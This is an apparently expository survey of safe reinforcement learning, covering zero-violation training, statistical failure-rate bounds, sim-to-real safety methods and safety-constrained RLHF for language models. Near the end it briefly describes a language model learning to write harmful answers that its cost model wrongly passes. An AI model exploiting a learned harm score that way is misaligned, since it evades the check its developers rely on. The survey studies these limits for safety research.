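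Suppose a robot is ten steps from a kerb, and each move takes it one step closer with probability 0.6 and one step further away otherwise. It hits the kerb after 50 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 35. A safer policy that moves closer with probability 0.55 takes 100 moves on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. With 100 sample runs and γ = 0.97, switching to the safer policy raises the bound on the average error from about 5 times the true value of F to about 190 times. The standard error rises only from about 6% of F to about 10%, so the paradox holds in this example but is much weaker than the bound suggests.

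The theorem also doesn't cover the safest policies. It assumes that the expected time to a violation is finite in every state that isn't completely safe. If the robot moves away from the kerb more often than towards it, it may never hit the kerb, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Experiments on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks provide better evidence. Without a remedy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task. The policy's cost also kept jumping late in training, when it should have settled.

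### A policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues train an additional policy to cause violations so that they have more examples of them. In the navigation tasks, the main policy steers around the hazards while the violation-seeking policy goes through them. They limit how far the two policies may differ so that the violations stay relevant to what the main policy might do.

The violation-seeking policy becomes active when the learner classifies more than 95% of recent situations as safe. It then collects half of the new data, and the total amount stays the same. Because this policy behaves differently from the main policy, the learner weights each of its samples to reflect how likely the main policy would have been to produce it.

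On most tasks, this gave about ten times as many examples of violations. In the four tasks where Yang and colleagues checked the estimates of F against the true values, the errors were much smaller. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per episode and the average return in the last tenth of training, over five runs:

| Task | Unsafe steps, main policy only | Unsafe steps, both policies | Return, main policy only | Return, both policies |
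|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |

The gains on PointGoal and Hopper are large. On PointPush, the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and a simpler method with a fixed penalty did slightly better, at 0.38. The results are close to zero, but 0.09 still means about nine unsafe steps per hundred episodes. The navigation tasks were easier versions of those in *SB-TRPO*, so the two sets of costs aren't comparable.

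Collecting more violations can make results worse. When the violation-seeking policy became active at 50% instead of 95%, average cost over eight tasks rose about sevenfold. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data differed too much from what the main policy would produce.

### The tolerance inside the method

This method for reaching zero violations also uses a tolerance. A neural network's estimate of F is slightly above zero almost everywhere, so requiring exactly zero would class nearly every action as unsafe. Yang and colleagues therefore accept any action whose estimated F is at most 0.1.

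With γ = 0.97, a certain violation 76 steps ahead has F just below 0.1, so the cut-off would allow the action that leads to it even if F were estimated perfectly. It would also allow an action with a 10% chance of a violation at the next step. The cut-off can be justified if dangerous situations always lead to a violation soon enough for F to exceed it, but this is an assumption about the task.

Changing the tolerance had the effect one would expect. The figures below are averages over eight tasks, as fractions of the cost and return of an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety:

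| Tolerance | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.878 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.938 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.964 |

An engineer who wants no violations therefore still has to balance a tolerance against reward, much as with ε-feasible policies. But this tolerance applies to a network's estimate, so it doesn't limit the true cost.

The remedy also requires a setting where violations do no harm. Yang and colleagues designed it for training in a simulator, with only the final policy deployed in the real world. A delivery robot that learns on the street would still face the paradox, because it can't be allowed to collide with pedestrians to collect better data.

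### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the finished policy has no violations at all in testing. How low is its true failure rate?

Let p be the probability of a failure on one run. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n:

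| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

(For ten runs the approximation gives 30%, so the table uses the exact formula.)

A benchmark score of zero violations is weak evidence when it comes from few episodes. *SB-TRPO* averages its rewards and costs over the latest 50 episodes of each training run. Even if all 50 were free of failures, the true failure rate could be more than one in twenty. Yun and colleagues' filtered drone completed 10,000 episodes without a failure, which is much better evidence but is still consistent with up to 300 failures in a million flights.

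To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, an operator needs three million runs without a failure. If each delivery takes half an hour, a hundred robots working day and night would need about 20 months. A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the operator would then need about 4.7 million runs in total.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the policy stays the same and that the test conditions match those of deployment. Three million deliveries in summer provide little evidence about safety on ice. If the operator retrains the policy, the count of runs starts again from zero. Choosing among many candidates can also mislead. If twenty policies each have a failure rate of exactly 3/n, on average one will pass a test of n runs by luck.

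The calculation also concerns the chance of any failure, so it suits a constraint that must hold on every run. Showing that a policy meets a limit on average cost requires different evidence, because such a limit allows some failures.

A simulator can produce three million runs cheaply. But the result is then a failure rate for the simulator.

### Policies that are safe only in the simulator

The delivery robot exceeds its collision limit on the street if it trains in a simulator where the fast route causes 0.20 collisions per run instead of the real 0.30. The policy will still meet the limit in simulated tests, no matter how many the operator runs.

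Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights or delays so that it depends less on any one set of values. But the constraint then holds only on average across the simulators, and the real street may be worse than that average.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty. The penalty depends on how much the simulated and real systems differ in the situations that the policy encounters. Measuring that difference would require real data, so their method, also called SPiDR, uses disagreement among the simulators as a substitute:

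1. **Simulate** one step of the policy in one version of the simulator.
2. **Repeat** the same step from the same state in several other versions.
3. **Measure** how much the predicted next states vary.
4. **Add** that variance, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the cost of the step.
5. **Train** on the higher costs with any standard constrained algorithm, and keep the original limit.

If the penalty raises the simulated cost of the robot's fast route from 0.20 to 0.30, the robot goes fast on one run in five, which is the right rate for the street. If the penalty raises it to 0.40, the robot goes fast on only one run in seven and earns 6.57 instead of 6.8. If the penalty is too small, the robot still breaks the limit.

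The theorem guarantees a safe policy on the real system if the penalty is always large enough to cover the mismatch between the simulators and that system. But the simulators can all be wrong in the same way. If none of them includes ice, they all predict good grip, and the variance among their predictions stays low even when the real road is icy.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. On both machines, domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also did better at the race car's task, because the policy from domain randomisation often drove too fast and overshot the target. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for uncertain simulators, it completed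 about 12% of trials under the default settings.

Six further tests used one simulator for training and a different one in place of the real world. SPiDR met the limit in all six, whereas plain training and domain randomisation failed in all six. In one, a race-car task, the training simulator left out effects that were present in the test. Only SPiDR met the limit there, which is some evidence that it can work even when all its training simulators leave out the same effects.

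These results on real machines are encouraging, and they show that SPiDR removes large violations. But ten trials without a fall can only rule out a fall rate above 26% for that policy, so the results don't show whether SPiDR also removes rare violations.

A fixed penalty also keeps the robot cautious after it has had time to learn what the street is like. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) adjusts the level of caution after deployment. The policy uses its first real experience to estimate what kind of environment it is in. It starts at a cautious risk level and accepts more risk as the estimate becomes more accurate.

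### Testing each policy before it runs

SPiDR changes how a policy is trained but does not check the finished policy against the real system. The obvious check is to run the policy there, but the operator wants to avoid that if the policy may be unsafe.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers a way around this. Its method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe baseline policy is already running on the real system. It uses records of the baseline's runs to estimate the cost of a new candidate policy before the candidate acts on that system.

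Suppose the robot's baseline goes fast on 10% of runs and the candidate would go fast on 15%. Each fast run in the records then gets a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each slow run a weight of 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. The weighted average cost is

0.10 × 1.5 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.944 × 0.05 = 0.0875,

which is the candidate's true expected cost. This works only if the baseline sometimes does what the candidate would do. If the baseline never takes the fast route, its records contain nothing about it.

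A finite set of records gives only an estimate, so Dejavu also needs a test. In this test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each recorded run, bets part of it that the weighted cost will fall below the limit. If the candidate's true expected cost is at or above the limit, these bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore deploy the candidate when the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of approving an unsafe candidate.

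This bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after each run and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary test with a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if the operator keeps checking and stops at the first good result.

### Keeping the guarantee for a lifetime

An operator who keeps improving the robot will run many such tests. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, the combined upper bound on the chance of at least one unsafe deployment reaches 100% after 20 tests, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

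Dejavu therefore starts with a total error allowance and releases it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. On its own, this would make later tests impossibly strict, so Dejavu passes the allowance of a successful test on to the next one. If every candidate passes, the allowance for each test settles at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the baseline's records for the next candidate.

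Tangri and Calliess prove that, over an unlimited series of updates, the probability of ever deploying a policy above the limit is at most this total plus the probability that the original baseline was unsafe. In their experiments, the two terms were 7.5% and 2.5%, so the lifetime risk was at most 10%. "Safe" here refers only to expected cost.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. A poor simulator produces worse candidates, which fail the test or need more data to pass it. The data needed also depends on the margin between the candidate's cost and the limit. When noise in the weighted costs is the main difficulty, a candidate with half the margin needs about four times as many runs. The robot's best policy within the limit has no margin, so no amount of data can reliably certify it. As with tightening, the operator has to settle for a slightly slower robot.

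The experiments covered three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task with hazards, and a small grid with icy squares. The "real" environments were also simulations, and the training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. Tangri and Calliess repeated each experiment 20 times:

| Method | Where the policy trains | Test before deployment | Violations of the limit | Reward |
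|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | In the "real" environment | No | Frequent | Highest |
| SPiDR | In the simulator | No | Stayed safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI, an earlier testing method | On data from the "real" environment | Yes | Stayed safe | Barely improved |
| Dejavu | In the simulator | Yes | Within the lifetime guarantee | Highest of the safe methods |

SPiDR needed a penalty tuned to each "real" environment, while Dejavu did not. Twenty repetitions can't confirm the 10% figure, because even if none produced an unsafe policy, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 14%. The assurance therefore depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

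Dejavu assumes that the weights have a known cap, that the runs are independent and that the real environment doesn't change. It cuts off any weight above the cap, and if this happens often, it underestimates the candidate's cost. It also needs a lot of data. The experiments allowed ten million steps in the "real" environment for each of the two larger tasks, which a simulated robot can supply much more easily than a physical one.

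### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech (2026) tried to combine a theorem about safety during training with the algorithms roboticists normally use. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the physical machines without further training.

Each update in their method starts from the policy change that would raise reward fastest, then adjusts it only as much as needed to keep expected cost from approaching its limit too quickly. The idea resembles a control barrier function, but it applies to the policy's parameters during training instead of the robot's position.

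With exact values for cost and its gradient (the direction in which cost rises fastest), and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit never leaves it. In practice, the learner has to estimate both from a batch of simulated episodes. For a policy that starts within the limit, the theorem states that, with high probability, the excess cost after every update is at most

ζ + e + (√m × ζ′ + e)² / M.

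Here ζ is the bias in the cost estimate (the error that remains however many episodes the learner collects), ζ′ is the bias in each component of the gradient, m is the number of policy parameters, and M is a constant that depends on the algorithm's settings. The sampling error e shrinks as the batch grows. If the policy starts above the limit, its excess cost falls towards this level during training.

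More episodes therefore reduce the possible violation only to the level set by the bias. Mestres and colleagues note that an engineer who wants to satisfy the constraint exactly with high probability can tighten it by the full possible violation. But this requires knowing how large that violation could be, and they have no tight bounds on the biases of the standard techniques in their experiments.

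The theorem also requires impractically large batches. For a network with 100,000 parameters and gradient components between −1 and 1, trained for 1,000 updates, keeping e at 0.1 with an overall failure probability of 5% would take about 460 million episodes per update.

In the main experiments, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. It had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 m while crawling. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the chance of any violation during an episode directly, but this tended to stall learning. They instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps, which also limits the chance of a violation, as in the work of Paternain and colleagues.

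In simulation, the new method had substantially fewer violations than PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, and the humanoid still learned its tasks. On squatting, the new method was safer than CPO and achieved a higher reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian for a similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but the constraint avoids the search for that weight, which differed greatly between tasks.

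On the physical drone, the policy avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues present the robot runs in videos, which show that the policies can transfer to physical robots, but not how often they fail.

They also state that their experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including those on the number of episodes and the size of the updates. The robots were still safer in practice than the theorem would suggest, so breaking these assumptions did no visible harm. However, the good results are therefore evidence about the algorithm, not the guarantee. Even if every assumption had held, the theorem would have covered only the simulator used for training. The policies relied on domain randomisation to transfer to the physical robots.

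## Language models trained under a limit on expected harm

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next piece of text. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. A single score works poorly when helpfulness and safety conflict, as when the most complete answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is also the most harmful.

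In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness, and much of the later work started from their method. They had crowdworkers judge the two separately, then trained one network to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model gives a helpfulness score R(x, y), and the cost model gives a harm score C(x, y), which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

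Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b,

where E is the average over prompts and the model's answers. They solved this with the primal-dual method. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

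### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary and the answers to them have a cost of −5. The other 1% ask for help with poisoning someone, and the model answers them all in full, at a cost of 20. The average cost is

0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 20 = −4.75.

With b = 0, this model has zero constraint violation. The poisoning answers would need a cost above 495 to break the limit.

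An average limit is weaker here than it was for the delivery robot because some costs are negative. A limit of zero would have ruled out the robot's collisions altogether, but a language model with b = 0 can give harmful answers to 20% of prompts if harmful answers cost 20 and harmless ones cost −5. A tolerance of ε = 0.5 raises this to 22%, so the choice between exact feasibility and ε-feasibility matters much less here than the decision to limit an average.

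Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Their alternative, RePO, replaces the cost of each answer with max(0, C), so a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers with cost at most 0 | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
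|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models averaged far below a limit of zero, but 9% and 23% of their answers exceeded it. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the last column doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors.

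In theory, RePO's objective is equivalent to requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but 4% to 9% of answers still had a cost above zero. The penalty can only rise during training, as in the car experiment with zero tolerance, so Peng and colleagues capped it.

### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit, because training relies on estimates from samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that the model must pass before release. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF or HC-RLHF, works like this:

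1. **Split the prompts.** Set some aside for the test and train only on the rest.
2. **Train under a pessimistic limit.** Require the average cost plus K standard deviations to be at most b. K combines the error margins for a training batch and for the test set, multiplied by 4 and 2. The extra caution is needed because training tries many versions of the model and may favour one that looks safe by luck.
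3. **Test the result.** Let the trained model answer the m prompts set aside, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate

   U = average cost + t × s/√m,

   where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m.
4. **Release or withhold.** If U is at most b, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep using the old model.

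With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is about 0.2, so at b = 0 a model with an average cost of −0.5 passes and one with −0.1 fails. The pessimistic limit in step 2, like tightening, makes a pass more likely, but only the test provides the guarantee.

Under the theorem, the procedure has at most a δ chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is above b. This cost is the learned cost model's score, averaged over prompts like those in the test. Even when δ = 0.1, more than 10% of released models could exceed the limit. If training produced only models slightly above the limit, up to one in ten would pass the test, and every released model would violate the limit. A developer who retrains and retests after each failure also gets more chances to pass by luck. Dejavu's shared error allowance addresses this problem for robots.

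The proof assumes that test prompts are independent, that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and that the sample average is normally distributed. The normal approximation is reasonable for the average of thousands of ordinary scores, but poor when most of the risk comes from rare, extreme answers. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to such an answer, a test set of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such prompt.

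Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B). They checked the guarantee on the smallest one by running the procedure 30 times with b = 0 and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time. None of the 30 released models exceeded the limit on a large separate data set. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the 10% the guarantee allows. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

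They also trained LLaMA3.2-3B once with each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. It also rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30.

The learned cost model classified 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF models' answers as harmless. The remaining 1% to 3% are consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average harm across answers.

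### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess:

maximise E[R] − λ × max(0, E[C] − b).

Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one applies only above the limit, so with any λ above 16 the delivery robot's best choice is to go fast with probability 0.2, exactly at the limit. Nobody knows the equivalent of 16 for a language model. Pandit and colleagues therefore prove a more general bound: the average cost is at most b + ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. (The proof needs rewards that are never negative. Otherwise λ must be twice as large.)

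The "certifiable" guarantee is therefore ε-feasibility for average harm, which may exceed its limit by up to ε. The guarantee also applies only to a model that maximises the objective perfectly, which training a neural network does not ensure. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, it would require a penalty λ of 100. In the experiments, a penalty of 30 already made many answers much less helpful, so Pandit and colleagues recommend a moderate value chosen by trial.

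### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every quantile, so its median answer would be less harmful than the reference model's median answer, and its worst 1% of answers less harmful than the reference model's worst 1%.

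The paper's method, RAD, uses a weaker constraint. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires a total of at least κ, without subtracting the increases in cost at other quantiles. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 on 99% of answers and 20 on the rest, and the new model's are −12 and 100. The total improvement is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which exceeds the κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst 1% of answers rose from 20 to 100.

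A developer can prevent this by giving weight only to the worst quantiles. RAD then bounds the tail's average cost, but only relative to the reference model and only if no part of the tail gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that any such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training.

The experiments with RAD used Qwen2.5-3B. The learned cost model classified 97% of answers from the tail-weighted version as harmless, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The tail-weighted version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as one would expect from weighting the tail. The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rated RAD's answer less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

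### Choosing among answers without retraining

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and control which answers reach the user. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) presents LARA, which picks the answer with the highest R − λC, where R is the reward and C is the cost. Raising λ lowers the average cost, so a simple search using a small sample of prompts finds the λ that just meets the limit.

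LARA bounds average harm. The theory describes an ideal reweighting of complete answers, which Best-of-N approximates. Chittepu and colleagues call the method a heuristic when the same score guides the choice of each word. The calibration can also fail if users' prompts differ from those in the sample. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Best-of-N with the calibrated λ gave the best balance among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF did better.

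Two other methods are meant to limit the harm of individual answers. Pandit and colleagues apply their penalty to each of N candidate answers and prove that the chosen one exceeds the limit b by at most ε, provided that λ is large enough and at least one candidate is within the limit.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond limiting expected harm. Its method, InferenceGuard, aims to keep every answer within a harm budget with probability 1. The costs counted against the budget can't be negative, so a harmless sentence can't offset a harmful one. The theorem applies to an optimal policy, while the practical version relies on a learned predictor and a limited search. In tests, 91.04% of answers were safe on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF.

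### Is the harm score right?

All of these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −5, which is within the limit, a language model can satisfy the constraint on every answer and still do harm.

Even an accurate score is hard to interpret. The robot's cost counted collisions, so its average had a plain meaning. A learned cost usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people judge answer y more harmful than answer y′ with probability

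1 / (1 + exp(C(y′) − C(y))).

The score therefore reflects how consistently people rank one answer above another, and a score of 10 need not mean twice the harm of 5. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score fits the comparisons equally well but can push a model over a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point by also training on answers labeled harmful or harmless. HC-RLHF leaves those labels out, so it is unclear what its limit of zero means. RAD partly avoids the problem because it compares two models, so a constant added to every score cancels.

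The scores also contain errors. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model ranked 70% of test pairs correctly and correctly classified 86% of answers as harmful or harmless. Some of this error reflects disagreement among the crowdworkers, who agreed with each other about safety only 67% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues argue that cost models trained on comparisons react to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model classed this answer as unsafe. Among 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model flagged at least 628 that experts considered safe. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers were scored as harmless. The result probably depends heavily on the prompts or on how the researchers applied the cost model.

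Pandit and colleagues also offer a less convincing theoretical explanation. They argue that comparisons can outweigh safety labels and give a safe answer a positive cost, because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. But Dai and colleagues' training formula includes both answers' labels with every comparison, so the labels' total weight grows with the number of comparisons. With that weighting, the safe answer in Pandit and colleagues' example gets a cost of −0.45 instead of 0.1.

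One reply to the objection is to build a better cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It passed 898 of 1,000 answers from their language model, and experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. Even if every answer met this cost model's limit, about one in sixteen could still be unsafe.

An imperfect score can still be useful. People labelled fewer answers as harmful after Safe RLHF, so training against the learned score did reduce harm as they judged it. This supports the training method, but a guarantee about the score still doesn't extend to harm itself.

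Training can also make the score less reliable, because the language model learns to write answers that the cost model passes, including harmful ones it passes by mistake. HC-RLHF's test on held-out prompts can't detect this, because the same cost model scores the answers. Best-of-N has a similar weakness, because more candidates mean more chances of finding an answer that the cost model gets wrong.

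In the LARA experiments, raising λ lowered the learned cost, but GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. GPT-4o-mini may well have been rating general quality. But its ratings would also have stayed nearly flat if the learned cost had fallen without the answers becoming noticeably less harmful. Only human ratings could show which explanation is correct.

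The strongest reply is to run the release test on human labels instead of learned scores. Count a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so the average is the share of harmful answers. HC-RLHF's test can then use Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative that doesn't assume normality. With 4,000 labelled answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.7 percentage points. To certify that at most 5% of answers are harmful, the developer would need to find that at most 3.3% of the test answers are harmful. Labelling new answers for every release is expensive, and people would still disagree about some of them. The limit would also still apply to an average, so all the harmful answers could be responses to the same kind of prompt.

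## What safety-critical deployment requires

An operator who accepts an excess of 0.001 collisions per run accepts about 1,000 extra collisions over a million runs. The operator could pay to repair 1,000 scratches on its own bins, but no city would permit 1,000 broken legs. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so whether an ε is acceptable depends on facts that the CMDP leaves out. The most important are whether the harm is reversible, whether the threshold already contains a margin, how many times the policy runs, and who bears the harm.

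### Can anyone undo the harm?

Money can compensate for a constraint violation that wastes electricity, but not for one that kills someone. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* reflects this difference by using "safe reinforcement learning" for problems where a violation causes partial or complete failure of the system. By that definition, a limit on power use is usually not a safety constraint.

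One machine can have limits of both kinds. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) presents a controller for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. The aircraft has a preferred range of altitude, speed and flight angle. If it drifts out of this range, the reward changes to encourage it to return. A safety filter enforces the hard physical limits, even during learning, because one exploratory action could put the aircraft beyond recovery.

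### Does the threshold already contain a margin?

If a delivery robot's permit allows 0.12 collisions per run and the operator sets the constraint limit b to 0.10, a policy that exceeds b by up to 0.02 still complies with the permit.

Two people can also count on the same margin for different purposes. Suppose the operator chose a limit of 0.10 because the robot's sensor misses one collision in eight. A measured rate of 0.105 then means a true rate of 0.12, which is the real limit, so only 0.005 remains for the learning algorithm. An engineer who doesn't know this and sets ε = 0.02 may deliver a policy with a measured rate of 0.12 and a true rate of 0.137. This mistake is easy to make when a regulator, an operator and a programmer each choose one of the numbers, so whoever sets ε needs to know what the existing margin is for.

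### How many times will the policy run?

The expected number of extra events is the excess per run times the number of runs:

| Excess per run | 1,000 runs | 1 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

An ε that suits a trial with one robot can be far too large for a fleet. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes about a million times as much data. Keeping ε at 0.001 and tightening the constraint threshold by 0.001 takes far less data and lowers the robot's reward by only about 0.2%.

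When a fleet runs one policy, a failure in learning affects every robot. With δ = 0.05, there may be a 5% chance that learning produces a policy that always goes fast. Over a million runs, that policy would cause 200,000 more collisions than the limit allows. If 200 robots each learned separately, about ten would learn the bad policy, causing around 10,000 excess collisions over the same number of runs. The expected excess is 10,000 in both cases, but with a shared policy the operator faces a 5% chance of 200,000 excess collisions instead of a fairly predictable 10,000. Large fleets therefore need a smaller δ as well as a smaller ε, and δ is much easier to reduce.

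### Who bears the harm?

A company has a reason to choose ε sensibly when it bears the consequences of violations itself, such as paying for excess electricity. But if its delivery robots hit pedestrians, other people are injured while the company benefits from faster deliveries, so it has a reason to choose an ε that is too large. The pedestrians never agreed to this tradeoff, which is a good argument for having someone other than the company set the limit.

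An average can also hide how unevenly the harm falls. Suppose the robot's fast route passes a school and the slow route crosses an industrial estate. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route on one run in five, but that route accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 collisions per run. Over 10,000 runs, this means 600 collisions outside the school and 400 on the estate. A CMDP can hold several costs, so the operator can give the school street its own limit, but only if someone anticipates the need for one.

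*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly tells aircraft manufacturers to also consider risks to people outside the aircraft, who are easy to overlook. Examples include a mechanic who could get an electric shock and ground crew standing near a door that moves unexpectedly.

### The failure rates that engineers accept

Engineers in established safety-critical industries don't aim for a failure rate of zero. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that works continuously, each level has a target range for dangerous failures per hour:

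| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at these rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Equipment that acts only in emergencies instead has a target failure probability per demand, based on how often the harm it prevents can be tolerated. If a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once in 20 years and the owner can justify one burst in 10,000 years, the protection system may fail on at most one demand in 500. That falls within level 2, which covers failure probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

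Civil aviation has a stricter target, and its origin is easy to follow. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators started from past accidents and attributed about 10% of them to aircraft systems, or four accidents per 10 million flight hours. They set a goal of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance among them:

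10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

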